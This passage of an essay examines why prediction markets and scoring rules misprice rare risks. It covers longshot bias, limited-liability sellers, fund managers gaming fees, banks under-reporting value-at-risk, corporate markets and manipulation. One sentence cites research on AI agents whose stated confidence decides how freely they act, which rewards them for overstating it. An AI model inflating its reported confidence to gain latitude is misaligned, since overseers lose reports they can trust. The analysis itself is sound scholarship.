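Bettors have overpaid for unlikely outcomes in many kinds of betting market, and Bürgi and colleagues found the same favourite-longshot bias on Kalshi. For Polymarket the answer depends on how one takes the average. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe used 588 million trades made between November 2022 and March 2026. For contracts bought below 10 cents, they calculated what each purchase would have earned before fees if the buyer had held it until settlement:

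| What counts equally | Average return | 95% interval | Payout frequency minus price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each dollar spent | −19.3% | −47.0% to +8.3% | −0.23 points |
| Each contract | −6.3% | −8.4% to −4.2% | +0.24 points |
| Each event | +4.1% | +1.3% to +6.9% | +0.20 points |

An event here is a heading that may cover many contracts, such as one for each candidate in an election. Longshot buyers tend to get worse returns on events with many contracts, which lowers the average across contracts. Their returns are worse still on the events where people spend the most on longshots. A trader who bought longshots in widely discussed elections would therefore probably have lost money, while one who spread small longshot bets across all events might have made a profit.

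The last column matters more to a reader who wants to know a risk. When each contract counts equally, cheap contracts paid out slightly more often than their prices implied, even though their buyers lost money on average. Both can be true because the same error is a much larger share of the money spent on a 1-cent contract than on an 8-cent one. Even an error of 0.24 points is larger than the plant's entire official risk.

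Returns on longshots also vary widely by subject. Buyers of political longshots lost 16% by contract and 46% by dollar. Buyers of sports longshots gained 2% by contract and 18% by dollar, though both gains could be due to chance. Buyers of weather longshots lost 25% by contract but gained 25% by dollar. Nobody has a comparable figure for industrial accidents, and it would be hard to estimate one from these results.

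Economists have proposed several reasons for the bias. People may misjudge small probabilities, treating one chance in 500 as if it were one in 100. They may also know the odds but enjoy the chance of a large win, as buyers of lottery tickets do. Differences of opinion can also raise the price, even if no trader makes a mistake or enjoys risk. Suppose everyone bets the same amount, as in the market Manski described, and 10% of traders put the probability at 11% while the rest put it at 1%. The average belief is 2%, but the price settles at 10 cents, because a dollar buys an optimist ten contracts at that price, while a pessimist has to put up 90 cents to sell one.

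Another explanation is the number of informed bettors. If 80% of the money is on one side, that is stronger evidence when it comes from 1,000 people with separate information than from ten. But both cases produce the same odds in a betting pool, because the odds there depend only on how much money is on each side. In a model by Ottaviani and Sørensen, favourites in busy markets therefore win more often than the odds imply. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe's results are consistent with this. Weighted by dollar, longshot buyers lost 29% in the contracts with the most previous trading and between 4% and 7% in the rest.

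They also tested whether impatience or inexperience could explain the losses. Measured by contract, buyers who accepted a seller's price lost 31%, but those who posted their own offers and waited still lost 3.5%. Buyers lost money at every level of experience and in markets with no reported fee. The tenth of accounts that had most favored longshots in the past made 27% of the following month's longshot purchases by value, but they lost 22%, only slightly more than the 20% that others lost. A small group of habitual longshot buyers therefore seems unlikely to explain the losses. Several of the other explanations fit the results, and they may all be partly right.

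### Paying extra for protection

People may also knowingly overpay for a contract because it pays when they most need the money. Suppose a café owner near the plant has $200,000 and would lose half of it in an accident. She believes the risk is 2% and values money at the logarithm of its amount, so a dollar is worth twice as much to her after an accident. She would buy her first contract at any price up to

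(0.02 × 2) / (0.02 × 2 + 0.98 × 1) = 0.039

or 3.9 cents, nearly twice what she thinks it will pay on average. The excess over 2 cents is a risk premium. She isn't making a mistake, and the purchase is sensible insurance, but an onlooker who reads the price as a probability would conclude that she believes 3.9%.

SimonM's *Risk Premiums vs Prediction Markets*, a forum post, explains when competition removes such premiums. If an accident at one plant would hurt only its neighbours, wealthy traders elsewhere can sell them contracts and undercut one another until the price is close to 2 cents. This is roughly how car insurance works, but it fails for events that hurt nearly everyone, such as a financial crisis, because few people are willing to owe money when they are already poorer. The premium also changes over time, so an observer can't simply subtract last year's premium from this year's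 price to find the probability.

SimonM suggests a limit on how far prices can stray from the true probability. Investors compare rewards for risk using the Sharpe ratio, which is an asset's expected profit divided by the standard deviation of that profit. If competition keeps this ratio below 0.5, prices should be within roughly a factor of ten of the true probability. Commenters disputed the 0.5, and even if it holds, the limit is too loose for tail risks. The payout of a $1 contract on a 0.2% risk has a standard deviation of about 4.5 cents, so a seller could charge 2.4 cents, twelve times the expected payout, before the ratio reached 0.5. One commenter proposed running a market for points alongside the real-money one and comparing their prices. A gap could indicate hedging, but it might only mean that people care less about points.

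Lock-up, whole-cent prices, a taste for long odds and demand for insurance all tend to raise the prices of rare events. This doesn't make up for under-reporting, because prices rise for safe plants as well as dangerous ones. A regulator who sees many prices of 2 or 3 cents will learn to ignore them, including the one the engineer's purchases produced.

### Sellers who cannot pay

Limited liability pushes the other way. Suppose a trader believes that a pipeline has a 5% chance of rupturing each year. He has $50,000 and sells a million claims that each pay $1 after a rupture, charging 2 cents apiece. He deals with his buyers directly, and nobody makes him set money aside. In a year without a rupture he keeps $20,000. After a rupture he owes $1 million but can hand over only $70,000, so he loses his original $50,000. His average profit is

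0.95 × $20,000 − 0.05 × $50,000 = $16,500.

If he had to pay in full, he would lose $30,000 a year on average. The buyers bear the difference, because he doesn't have most of the money he promised them. He would still make a profit if he charged only 0.3 cents, so we can infer almost nothing about how likely he thinks the event is from the price at which he is willing to sell.

The same problem undermines the logarithmic score, the rule that looked strongest for small probabilities, because it depends on a penalty that the engineer can't pay. If she faces a multiplier of $35,400 and has savings of $50,000, any report below about 24% costs her all her savings after an accident. Below that level, a lower report costs her less in years without an accident, so her best report is zero.

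A seller like this can charge less than half the fair price and still look skilful for a long time. His chance of ten years without a rupture is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If the true risk were 2%, the chance would be about 82%. Ten profitable years are therefore only about 1.4 times as likely for a seller who prices the risk correctly as for one who badly underprices it.

### Why pay schemes cannot screen them out

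The seller may also be gambling with other people's money. *The Hedge Fund Game* (Foster and Young, 2007) describes a fund manager who raises $100 million and promises to beat the return on government bonds. He sells 111 claims that each pay $1 million if an event with a 10% chance happens that year, such as an unusually large rise in the stock market. He charges the fair price of $100,000 per claim and invests the proceeds, along with the original $100 million, in Treasury bills at 4%. If the event doesn't happen, he owes the buyers nothing and reports a return of about 15.5%. If it does, he owes them $111 million, which leaves the fund with about $4.5 million.

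Oz charges investors 2% of the fund each year, plus 20% of returns above the benchmark. Over five years he expects to collect more than $19 million, and there is a 59% chance that the fund closes without a crash and nobody finds out. The claims he sells are always fully covered, so the buyers are safe and only his investors lose money.

Foster and Young prove that an unskilled manager can imitate any series of steady excess returns in this way, without knowing how a skilled manager would earn them. To appear to beat the benchmark by 5% with a $100 fund, he sells 105 claims of $1 each on an event with a 4.76% chance. He collects $5 for them and holds $105, enough to cover them all. With a probability of 1/1.05, or 95.2%, the event doesn't happen and he keeps the $105. Otherwise he loses everything. His chance of going ten years without being exposed is 1/1.05¹⁰, or 61%.

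Investors might try to deter him by changing how they pay. Foster and Young consider three reforms:

- **Paying only at the end.** Suppose the manager receives 20% of the total excess return after ten years, and the benchmark investment doubles in that time. If he fakes an extra 3% a year, he has a 74% chance of collecting 13.8% of the fund's original size, and otherwise gets nothing. He risks none of his own money.
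- **Making him invest in the fund.** He sells the claims at a fair price, so on average his own stake neither gains nor loses from the scheme. He still expects to collect fees from everyone else, and he may be able to cancel his own risk by betting the other way elsewhere.
- **Making him pay a penalty.** Suppose he must deposit $1 million and forfeits it if the fund crashes. If he fakes 3% a year for ten years, he has a 74.4% chance of earning the fee and a 25.6% chance of losing the deposit. The scheme is worthwhile if the fee exceeds $344,000. A skilled manager who really can earn an extra 3% a year would have made $344,000 more by investing the $1 million herself, so she needs the same fee to take the job.

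The skilled and unskilled managers have the same minimum fee, whatever the deposit and the target return. If x is the total growth relative to the benchmark and δ is the deposit, both require a fee above δ(x − 1). A penalty large enough to keep out the unskilled manager therefore keeps out the skilled one too. This assumes that neither is risk-averse. An unskilled manager who is afraid of losing his deposit might stay away at a fee that a skilled manager would accept, but investors can't observe how risk-averse each manager is.

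In *Gaming Performance Fees By Portfolio Managers*, Foster and Young (2010) conclude that no pay scheme can separate skilled managers from unskilled ones by their past returns alone. Postponing bonuses or reclaiming them after losses doesn't solve the problem unless investors can see what the managers hold.

For prediction markets, the danger is greatest when someone trades with a fund's or an employer's money and receives a bonus for each good year. In such a job, the pipeline seller doesn't need to think 2 cents is a fair price, because the premiums count as his profits and somebody else will pay for the rupture. Enough traders in his position can hold the price of a 5% risk at 2 cents.

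### What collateral and open books change

An exchange can deal with a seller's limited liability by making him deposit the full payout in advance. With $50,000 he can then sell only about 51,000 contracts at 2 cents, because he must put up 98 cents for each. If he believes the event has a 5% chance, he expects to lose 3 cents per contract, so he has no reason to sell below 5 cents. Kalshi and Polymarket contracts generally work this way, which is why the lock-up of collateral matters so much on them. Requiring less collateral would make overpriced contracts easier to correct, but it would also let in sellers who can't pay after a disaster.

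Collateral doesn't help Oz's investors, because the collateral is their own money. Foster and Young argued in a 2008 commentary, *The Not-So-Real-McCoy*, that only far greater transparency would help. An investor who can see that a fund has sold claims on a rupture can work out what a rupture would cost before one happens, and a series of profitable years will no longer impress her.

But she still needs her own estimate of the risk to decide whether 2 cents was a fair price. Positions can also be hard to read. Foster and Young call it "extremely challenging" to design measures of risk that a manager can't evade with derivatives. Polymarket's trades are public, so anyone can follow an account's purchases and sales. However, one person can have several accounts, and someone who looks safe in one may have sold many contracts on the same disaster in another. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe also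 point out that their trading data miss some of the ways contracts enter or leave an account.

### How many events it takes to check

Without a view of the positions, an observer has to judge small probabilities by results, and this takes a lot of events. Suppose she wants to know whether contracts priced at 1 cent really carry a 1% risk or a 2% risk. She accepts a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting 1% when it is true, and wants an 80% chance of noticing if the risk is 2%. The standard approximation for the number of independent events is

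n = [(1.645·√(0.01 × 0.99) + 0.842·√(0.02 × 0.98)) / (0.02 − 0.01)]²

which comes to about 800. An exact calculation gives a somewhat larger number, because accidents come in whole numbers. Telling 10% from 20% by the same standard takes only about 70 events, and telling 0.1% from 0.2% takes about 8,000.

The engineer's disagreement with the official figure is easier to settle because the two estimates differ by a factor of ten. With 150 plant-years of records, an observer could reject the 0.2% estimate if there were two or more accidents. If the risk were 0.2%, she would wrongly reject that estimate less than 4% of the time, and if it were 2%, she would correctly reject it about 80% of the time. Fifteen similar plants could supply those records in ten years, but these percentages hold only if their accidents are independent. If all 15 buy valves from the same supplier, their records provide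 much less evidence.

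## Reporters who lose by revealing a risk

Until there are enough accident records to test the official figure, a manager can learn about the sticking valves only from people who have seen them, and those people may have good reasons to keep quiet. The fourth premise of the central argument was that the reporter has no stake in the price. That premise is false if the engineer's bonus depends on a clean safety record, because the higher the risk she reports, the more she stands to lose.

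### How far a small cost moves the report

Suppose the insurer pays the engineer by the Brier score, and a report of r also costs her k·r, measured in the same units as the score. The cost might be a smaller bonus or a worse assignment. If she believes p, she chooses r to maximise

1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)² − k·r.

The derivative with respect to r is −2(r − p) − k, which is zero at r = p − k/2. She therefore reports k/2 below her true belief, whether that belief is 2% or 60%. If her belief is 2%, k = 0.04 is enough to bring her report down to zero.

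That cost is tiny in dollars. If the insurer pays $1,000 times the score, k = 0.04 means that each percentage point she reports costs her 40 cents. Reporting zero instead of 2% saves her 80 cents and lowers her expected payment from the insurer by 40 cents.

Under the logarithmic score she maximises p·ln r + (1 − p)·ln(1 − r) − k·r. Setting the derivative to zero gives

p − r = k·r(1 − r)

and with the same belief and the same k, her best report is 1.92%. These are her best reports at several costs, if she believes 2% and the multiplier is $1,000 under both rules:

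| Cost of each percentage point reported | Best report, Brier | Best report, logarithmic |
|---|---|---|
| 4 cents | 1.80% | 1.99% |
| 40 cents | 0% | 1.92% |
| $10 | 0% | 1.01% |
| $250 | 0% | 0.08% |

Each rule is built from a curve G, and the two rules differ because their curves bend differently. The more sharply the curve bends, the faster a reporter loses money by shading her report. For small costs, she shades it by about k divided by the second derivative of G. That derivative is 2 everywhere for the Brier score. For the logarithmic score it is 1/(p(1 − p)), which is 4 at a belief of 50% but 51 at a belief of 2%. The logarithmic rule therefore protects reports of rare events much better, but at $250 per percentage point the engineer's best report is still lower than the official 0.2%.

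The same multiplier puts different amounts of money at stake under the two rules. If the engineer honestly reports 2%, an accident leaves her $960 worse off than a quiet year under the Brier rule and $3,892 under the logarithmic rule. The insurer could equalise these amounts by cutting the logarithmic multiplier to $247. A cost of 40 cents per point would then lower her report to 1.73%, which is still far more accurate than zero.

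The comparison also assumes that the insurer can collect what she owes. If she has less than about $4,900, limited liability makes zero her best report under the logarithmic rule, even without a career cost. A serious career cost, such as $250 per point, requires much higher stakes. To keep her logarithmic report within a tenth of her belief, the insurer would then need a multiplier of about $250,000, and she would owe about $1 million after an accident.

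### Why any reward for the report itself causes trouble

Any strictly proper rule stops being strictly proper if we add a reward or loss that varies with the report, whether or not it does so in a straight line. Suppose we add an amount f(r), which depends only on the report, to both payments. In the tangent construction, the gap between the two payments, S(r, 1) − S(r, 0), equals G′(r), the slope of the curve, and adding f(r) to both leaves that gap unchanged. If the new rule were also proper, its curve would therefore have the same slope as G at every point, so it could only be G shifted up or down by a fixed amount. That shift is f(r), so f(r) has to be constant. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) applies this result to AI agents whose stated confidence decides how freely they may act, which rewards them for overstating it.

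An insurer who knew the engineer's career cost, k, could cancel it by paying her a bonus of c for each unit of reported probability. Her best report under the Brier score would then be p + (c − k)/2, which is honest when c = k. But the insurer has to estimate k very accurately. With a $1,000 multiplier, overestimating the cost by 10 cents per percentage point would raise her report from 2% to 2.5%.

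In many workplaces, reporting a risk hurts the reporter only if the estimate reaches a threshold. Suppose any estimate of 1% or more triggers a safety review, which the engineer's manager would resent. If she believes the risk is 2%, reporting just under 1% lowers her expected payment by 10 cents under the $1,000 Brier rule and by $3.91 under the logarithmic one. If avoiding the review is worth more than that to engineers like her, the insurer will receive many estimates just below 1%.

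Wüthrich, York and Parkes (2023), in *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives*, ask whether a cleverer scheme could get round this. In their example, a city consults experts about the chance of an extreme storm and spends more on flood barriers the higher their average estimate. One expert has ties to a builder and gains from every dollar the city spends. Another owns property that the barriers would make less valuable. The city may choose any payment rule, and any rule for turning reports into spending. Wüthrich and colleagues prove that if the city's ideal spending depends at all on the experts' beliefs, no combination of rules always produces it. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the distortion in spending that the city must be prepared for is

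(γ/β) · ℓ²/n

where γ is the experts' combined stake in each dollar of spending, β is the budget for paying them, ℓ is the rate at which spending rises with their average estimate, and n is the number of experts. Doubling the budget halves the distortion, and so does doubling the number of experts while γ and β stay the same. Doubling ℓ quadruples it, because each false report then moves twice as much money and the experts also have twice as much reason to make one.

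They design a scheme that comes close to this limit by concentrating the payments where the decision is most sensitive to the reports. They also find one exception to the impossibility. If the stake comes from a bribe, a large enough budget makes bribery unprofitable and the experts report honestly. The exception doesn't apply to an engineer's stake in her own career, because nobody has to pay to create it.

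### Banks that report their own risk

Large banks provide the best field evidence on whether people shade their reports in this way, because regulators make them report a risk estimate every day and then count how often their losses exceed it. This estimate, called value-at-risk or VaR, is the loss a bank expects to exceed on only a given small fraction of days. If a bank reports a one-day 99% VaR of $57 million, it should lose more than $57 million from trading on about one day in 100. Regulators call such a day an exception.

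A higher VaR is expensive because it increases the capital a bank has to hold. The Basel Committee's international rules required capital equal to at least three times the ten-day VaR, which is usually the one-day figure multiplied by the square root of ten. For a bank reporting a one-day VaR of $57 million, that comes to about $540 million. Banks calculate VaR with their own models and have considerable freedom in choosing them, so they can lower the figure without making an obviously false statement.

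To discourage this, regulators count the exceptions over the past year. A bank with four or fewer is in the green zone and keeps the multiplier of 3. A bank with five to nine is in the yellow zone, where the multiplier rises towards 4 and the bank has to show that its model is sound. A bank with ten or more is in the red zone, where the multiplier is 4 and the regulator may forbid the bank to use its own model.

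This schedule is a weak scoring rule. The multiplier can rise by only a third, so a bank that reported half its true VaR would need less capital than an honest bank even after the maximum increase. The bank also gets the saving immediately and faces the penalty later, if at all. If the schedule makes banks more honest, it must do so mostly through the threat of scrutiny and of losing permission to use their own models.

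In *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017) tested whether banks under-report risk when capital is hardest to raise. They used 497 quarterly observations from 2002 to 2013 on 16 commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe. They compared each bank's equity at the start of a quarter with its exceptions during that quarter. They controlled for lasting differences between banks and for shocks that hit all banks in the same quarter.

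Exceptions are a good measure of under-reporting because a bank that takes more risk should not have more of them. It should report a higher VaR, and its losses should still exceed that figure on one day in 100, or 0.63 times in a typical quarter. The sample average was 0.54. But when a bank's equity fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more exceptions in the next quarter. Begley and colleagues estimate that this corresponds to under-reporting VaR by about 20%. If daily gains and losses follow a normal curve, a VaR that is 20% too low produces about eight exceptions a year instead of two or three.

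The effect was larger when banks had more to gain from under-reporting, as when they had large trading businesses or when their share price had fallen, which makes new capital harder to raise. In the last quarter of 2008, just after Lehman Brothers collapsed, a fall of one standard deviation in equity was associated with 4.35 more exceptions. Banks with little equity also adjusted their reported VaR less when markets had been volatile, though the evidence is weaker.

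Begley and colleagues use the penalty zones to address the objection that the financial crisis could have both damaged some banks' equity and made their models inaccurate, without any bank deliberately understating its risk. A bank that expects to end up in the yellow zone has less to lose from another exception than one that could still stay in the green zone. Banks with four to eight exceptions in the previous three quarters averaged 2.38 exceptions in the next quarter, compared with 0.28 for banks with three or fewer. Past exceptions could also indicate a bad model, but the researchers found no comparable effect when they placed the boundary at other numbers of exceptions.

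This only partly answers the objection, because the yellow group has just 24 observations. The main result also depends heavily on the crisis. When Begley and colleagues exclude mid-2007 through 2009 and keep their full controls, they can no longer distinguish the effect from zero. The study is therefore good evidence that banks' reports became less reliable when capital was scarce, and somewhat weaker evidence that the banks intended it.

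Later work on the models makes intent more plausible. *Strategic Risk Modelling by Banks* (Merrouche, Mariathasan and Sizova, 2026) uses hand-collected data on the modelling methods banks chose. Banks with less capital tended to choose less conservative methods. Banks that used a softer simulation method had more market risk than others but reported less of it.

In calmer years, banks seem to have overstated their risk instead. Between 2002 and 2006, the banks in Begley and colleagues' sample averaged only 0.09 exceptions a quarter, about a seventh of what accurate reports would have produced. Earlier research had found similar caution at six large American banks between 1998 and 2000, and *Do banks overstate their Value-at-Risk?* (Pérignon, Deng and Wang, 2008) examined the question directly. Calm markets may account for some of this. But a bank with plenty of capital also has a reason to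 overstate its risk, since a slightly higher VaR costs it little and keeps it safely in the green zone.

So the same rules can push a bank's reported risk up or down, depending on how much the bank needs capital that year. A regulator can't correct for this by adding a fixed percentage to every figure. Begley and colleagues suggest comparing each bank's exceptions with the average for all banks in the same quarter, because a market surprise affects all banks, whereas some may under-report when others don't. They also suggest making the penalty depend on how scarce capital was when the bank reported.

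### Markets among employees

Companies have the same problem with their own staff. In his introduction to *Corporate Applications of Prediction Markets*, Strumpf (2009) writes that executives rely on middle managers to decide which information to pass on to them. Those managers may leave out anything that reflects badly on them, and may punish subordinates who contradict them. A market in which employees trade anonymously could let bad news reach executives without going through the managers. Strumpf wrote that more than a hundred companies had run internal markets in the previous decade or so.

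Some small early experiments had encouraging results. At Siemens in the late 1990s, employees traded on whether a software project would meet its deadline, and the prices indicated a delay while the company's planning tools still showed that it could finish on time. Midas Oracle's *Prediction Markets Timeline* (2007) reports that Hewlett-Packard ran markets on its printer sales between 1996 and 1999, and that they mostly did better than the official forecasts. The Siemens market is closer to the engineer's situation, because members of a project team have more reason to hide a delay than anyone has to hide a forecast of printer sales.

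The most detailed study, *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013), uses trading records from Google, Ford and Koch Industries, a large producer of fuels, chemicals and other materials. Google let all its employees trade, mostly on whether the company would meet its quarterly goals. Ford invited staff in marketing, engineering and design to forecast weekly sales of six models and to predict which new features would appeal to focus groups. Koch chose 58 employees to forecast commodity prices, economic statistics and political events.

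Google, Ford and Koch offered small rewards in their prediction markets. Google spent $10,000 a quarter, or $25 to $100 per active trader, on a raffle that gave better traders more tickets. Ford gave away several $100 gift certificates, and Koch only publicised the names of its best traders. Few people would risk a promotion for these rewards, so the markets are a fair test of what happens when career incentives are much larger than the payment for trading well.

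The forecasts were mostly good. Ford's sales market had a mean squared error 25% lower than that of the company's expert, though with only 78 forecasts, the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.104). Traders at Google and Koch also did better than the experts who had set the ranges for each contract, although those experts may not have put much effort into setting them. Prices at Google and Koch were close to calibrated. Ford's market in new features did badly, and features priced below 70 cents succeeded much less often than their prices implied.

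Prices in Google's prediction markets were too optimistic, especially about whether projects would finish on time. The markets on product quality and on demand for Google's products showed no clear optimistic bias. Employees have more control over deadlines than over quality or demand, and more reason to look good by predicting that they will meet them. People who worked on the project, or were friends of someone who did, made about 10% of trades. They were more likely than other traders to bet on success, and they did not profit from their inside knowledge.

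Some of that optimism may have been sincere. On days when Google's share price rose by 2%, contracts on good outcomes were priced 3 to 4 percentage points higher than usual, and the effect disappeared within two days. Newly hired employees were optimistic too, perhaps because they mistook the company's targets for forecasts. Google advised its staff to set goals that they would meet about 65% of the time. Neither pattern looks like an attempt to impress a manager. Cowgill and Zitzewitz conclude that strategy, overconfidence, mood and inexperience probably all contributed.

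Other employees corrected much of the error. Programmers and staff at the main offices tended to bet against the optimists and made money. The bias had essentially disappeared by the end of the period studied, as traders gained experience and the less successful ones dropped out. Google's prices became accurate because well-informed people with no stake in a project were free to bet against those who had one. This correction requires information to spread beyond the project team. If only the engineer has seen the valves stick, no disinterested colleague knows enough to correct the price.

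Traders at Google also seem to have felt free to predict failure. The company missed its goal of hiring a particular senior executive for six quarters in a row, and traders had given it poor odds. The executive who announced this joked that he was "shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing at this company". Management then changed its plans and filled the post the next quarter. The outcome was good, but Google was unusually open with its staff, and few of the traders could be blamed for the failure.

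### The Microsoft ship date

People who recommend company prediction markets often tell a story about Microsoft. In the account reproduced by KDnuggets (2007), a manager was responsible for internal testing software due a few months later, in November 2004. After hearing a talk by Todd Proebsting, a researcher at the company, the manager asked him for a market on when the team would finish. Proebsting created six contracts: before November, November, December, January, February, and after February. According to the blog Bayesian Investor's notes from a conference on prediction markets, Proebsting said that a market, probably this one, predicted a ship date much better than the manager did.

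Microsoft tried the idea many more times. In a 2007 presentation, *Prediction Markets at Microsoft*, Henry Berg, who worked on the company's markets, listed twelve that forecast project schedules across six product groups. He called them "extremely accurate, sometimes uncannily so". The highest-priced contract was usually right, and when it was wrong, the real date was usually in the period just before or after.

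But Berg also acknowledged that there was too little data to score the markets properly, and often no official forecast to compare them with. So the evidence that they beat Microsoft's managers is mostly testimony from the people who ran them. That testimony is believable, because software projects often finish late and the programmers usually know first. It doesn't show how much more managers learned from the markets than they could have from an anonymous survey of the same team.

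### Anonymity and its limits

The engineer has two reasons to fear a high price. Her manager might find out that she caused it, and anonymity helps with this. But the price might also have consequences that hurt her no matter who caused it, and anonymity doesn't help with those.

The reporter's anonymity has to be very good. If she can buy 10,000 contracts at 0.2 cents each, she expects to make $180. If she would lose a promotion worth $20,000 by being found out, she will trade only if she thinks the chance of discovery is below 0.9%. That may be realistic in a market with thousands of traders and hundreds of questions. But if only three people have inspected the valves, a manager who sees the price jump from 0.2 cents to 2 cents has three suspects, even if the software hides who traded. She also has to collect her winnings without anyone at the plant noticing, and after a serious accident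 people will look closely at who profited.

Some companies have let their traders be identified. The earliest internal market that Midas Oracle could identify was one Hanson set up at the software company Xanadu around 1990. In a discussion under Overcoming Bias' *A 1990 Corporate Prediction Market*, a participant notes that it was not anonymous, "which may indeed have been a mistake". Koch and Google both published the names of successful traders because recognition was a large part of the reward. A company that hides traders' names has to reward them some other way. It could let employees trade under pseudonyms and have an outside firm pay the prizes, but employees would have to trust that firm.

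The engineer's second reason for fear remains even if nobody can identify her. Suppose she would lose $30,000 if the plant closed, and raising the price to 2 cents would make closure one percentage point more likely. Her expected loss would be $300, more than the $180 she would make. Everyone else who works at the plant has a similar reason not to raise the price.

The engineer has less reason to stay silent when more people know about the risk. If nine colleagues have also seen the valves and one of them is bound to trade, her silence won't save the plant, so she may as well collect the profit herself. Wüthrich and colleagues found a similar effect in panels of experts, where more reporters leave less room for distortion. A sponsor therefore has a reason to show the valves to more people before opening the market.

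### Traders with nothing to lose

A sponsor can also bar people with a stake in the outcome from trading. General Electric ran a market in which employees traded on research proposals, and the proposal with the highest price received the budget. Proposers could trade too, and they eagerly bought their own proposals. In a commentary in the special issue that Strumpf edited, the economist Marco Ottaviani suggested forbidding this, or at least disclosing which trades were theirs. He warned that they could still ask friends to buy, or try to push down the prices of rival ideas. Google's records support the warning about friends, since friends of project members also traded optimistically.

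Exclusion does more harm in markets on hazards, because the people with the most to lose from a high price are often the ones who have seen the problem. A rule against trading on your own plant would exclude the engineer. The sponsor would have to rely on people who know about valves but don't depend on this plant, such as engineers at the company's other sites or recently retired staff. A contractor who services the valves might know just as much, but he would have a stake in a high price because it could win him the repair job. Outsiders who have never been inside the plant will probably give the official 0.2% as their honest estimate.

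Opening the market to more people also means telling more people about the problem. Google left some of its most sensitive goals out of its markets because any employee could trade and the details were too confidential to share that widely. A company is likely to be at least as secretive about a hazard that could bring lawsuits. If it limits the market to a few trusted employees, those employees will have less anonymity, and fewer disinterested traders will be there to correct the ones with a stake.

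### Why so many company markets closed

When Microsoft was starting its trials, Proebsting told Time for *The End Of Management?* that if a market showed a project running late, executives could ask what the traders knew that they didn't. By 2007, Berg had found that many managers did not want this information. Some of the schedule markets "undermined management", in his words, and in one extreme case somebody shut a market down early. Everyone could see the prices, so a whole team might learn that its project was late before the manager had a plan. Berg thought an accurate forecast could very easily alienate the people who were supposed to use it.

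These managers also had an outside stake, though they weren't trading. A manager who has promised delivery in November loses face when the November contract falls to a few cents, and she may also have the authority to cancel the market. Strumpf expected middle managers to lobby against markets that threatened their control over information. Berg advised finding a sponsor senior enough to keep a market open despite their resistance.

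They also had more respectable objections. Berg listed the worry that forecasting a delay might cause one, because people might stop trying or a trader might hold up the work to win a bet. Project managers asked what they were meant to do with the results. People weren't interested in the market when a project was on time, and were too busy for it when the project was late. Finance departments already had forecasts and saw no need for better ones.

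Google's history suggests that indifference can damage a prediction market as much as hostility. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, Google's first market, Prophit, closed after the employees who started it moved on and those who remained had no clear use for it. A second, Gleangen, began in 2020. Schwartz's *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google* (2024) describes legal obstacles to Prophit and difficulty in turning Gleangen's forecasts into decisions. Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland generally preferred other forecasting methods in *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting* (2021), a report for the lending company Upstart.

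It is hard to know how many markets closed because they revealed something unwelcome. Companies rarely explain such decisions, and the people who write about them are mostly disappointed organisers. A market that gave executives no useful information would also have closed. At Microsoft, most of the groups that tried a market early on found the experiment interesting, but by 2007 none had made it a regular part of its business.

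Berg noticed that a market on a controversial question might never be run again, while one on an uncontroversial question might attract too few traders to keep going. He recommended starting with a harmless question to build up a pool of experienced traders. A market on the chance of a serious accident would be highly controversial, and the plant manager who would have to approve it probably also signed off on the 0.2% figure.

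## Attempts to push the price away from the truth

An outside exchange can list the accident contract without the plant manager's approval, but the manager can trade on it. If the engineer's purchases have raised the price to 2 cents and the manager would rather the safety inspectors saw 0.2 cents, he can sell contracts until the price comes down.

Price manipulation means making trades that the trader expects to lose money on, in order to change the beliefs of people who watch the price. If the manager has read the maintenance records and privately agrees with the engineer, he is manipulating the price when he sells at 2 cents. If he sincerely trusts the official figure, he expects to profit from the same sale and is at worst mistaken. His orders could be identical in both cases, so an observer can rarely recognise manipulation from the trades alone. It would be better to test whether he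 would still sell if the price were secret, but nobody can run that test.

Other behaviour meets only part of this definition. The café owner who pays 3.9 cents for insurance expects to lose money, but she doesn't care what anyone infers from the price. Alice, who bluffed when her coin landed tails, wanted to mislead Bob, but only to win money from him in the same market. A wash trader trades with himself through two accounts, or with an accomplice. This makes a market look busy and costs him little more than the fees. Someone who sabotages the valves or falsifies the accident report also cheats, but by changing the event or the ruling on it.

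### The manipulator as a subsidy

Macey and Enriques (2026), in *Different Markets, Different Regulatory Priorities*, argue that manipulation by trading is usually self-defeating. The manipulator trades at prices he believes are wrong, and the contract eventually pays a dollar or nothing. Unless he can fool others long enough to close his position, he loses money to the traders who correct the price. This is a good reason to expect few people to manipulate for trading profits, but the argument is weaker when the manipulator has an outside stake, because he may be willing to lose money on his trades.

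Robin Hanson argues that the manager's loss does some good because it rewards informed traders. If the manager keeps selling contracts worth 2 cents for 0.2 cents, a trader who knows about the valves can buy 10,000 contracts and expect to make $180. Normally, her buying would raise the price and end the opportunity. Because he keeps selling, she can keep buying, and other people have a reason to find out about the valves too.

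*A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) adds a manipulator to a standard model of trading that Albert Kyle published in 1985. In Kyle's model, an informed trader and noise traders place orders, and a dealer who sees only the total sets the price at his best estimate of the asset's value. The manipulator has a target price, and his dissatisfaction grows with the square of the price's distance from it. The dealer doesn't know the target, but he knows its average. If manipulators usually want a low price, he expects some selling and allows for it, so the average target has no effect on prices.

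Only the unpredictable part of the manipulator's orders is left, and it works like noise. In Kyle's basic model, the informed trader's expected profit is half the product of the standard deviations of the contract's value and the noise. If a manipulator doubles the noise, each order moves the price half as much, the informed trader orders twice as much, and her expected profit doubles. The price is then exactly as accurate as before. It becomes more accurate if the extra profit leads traders to gather more information.

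Hanson's Overcoming Bias post *Rah Price Manipulators* distinguishes this average effect from the effect of a particular trade. When the manager sells, the price falls. But the possibility that someone like him is selling attracts informed traders, which makes the price more accurate on average across all potential manipulators. Hanson was replying to the writer Matt Yglesias, who had argued that coal and oil companies might willingly lose money in a climate market to undercut clean-energy laws. Hanson concedes that the theory depends on assumptions and offers no guarantees.

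At least three of those assumptions matter for the plant. One is that other traders know manipulation is possible. If they don't consider it, they will treat the manager's sales as evidence that somebody knows the plant is safe, and lower their own estimates of the risk.

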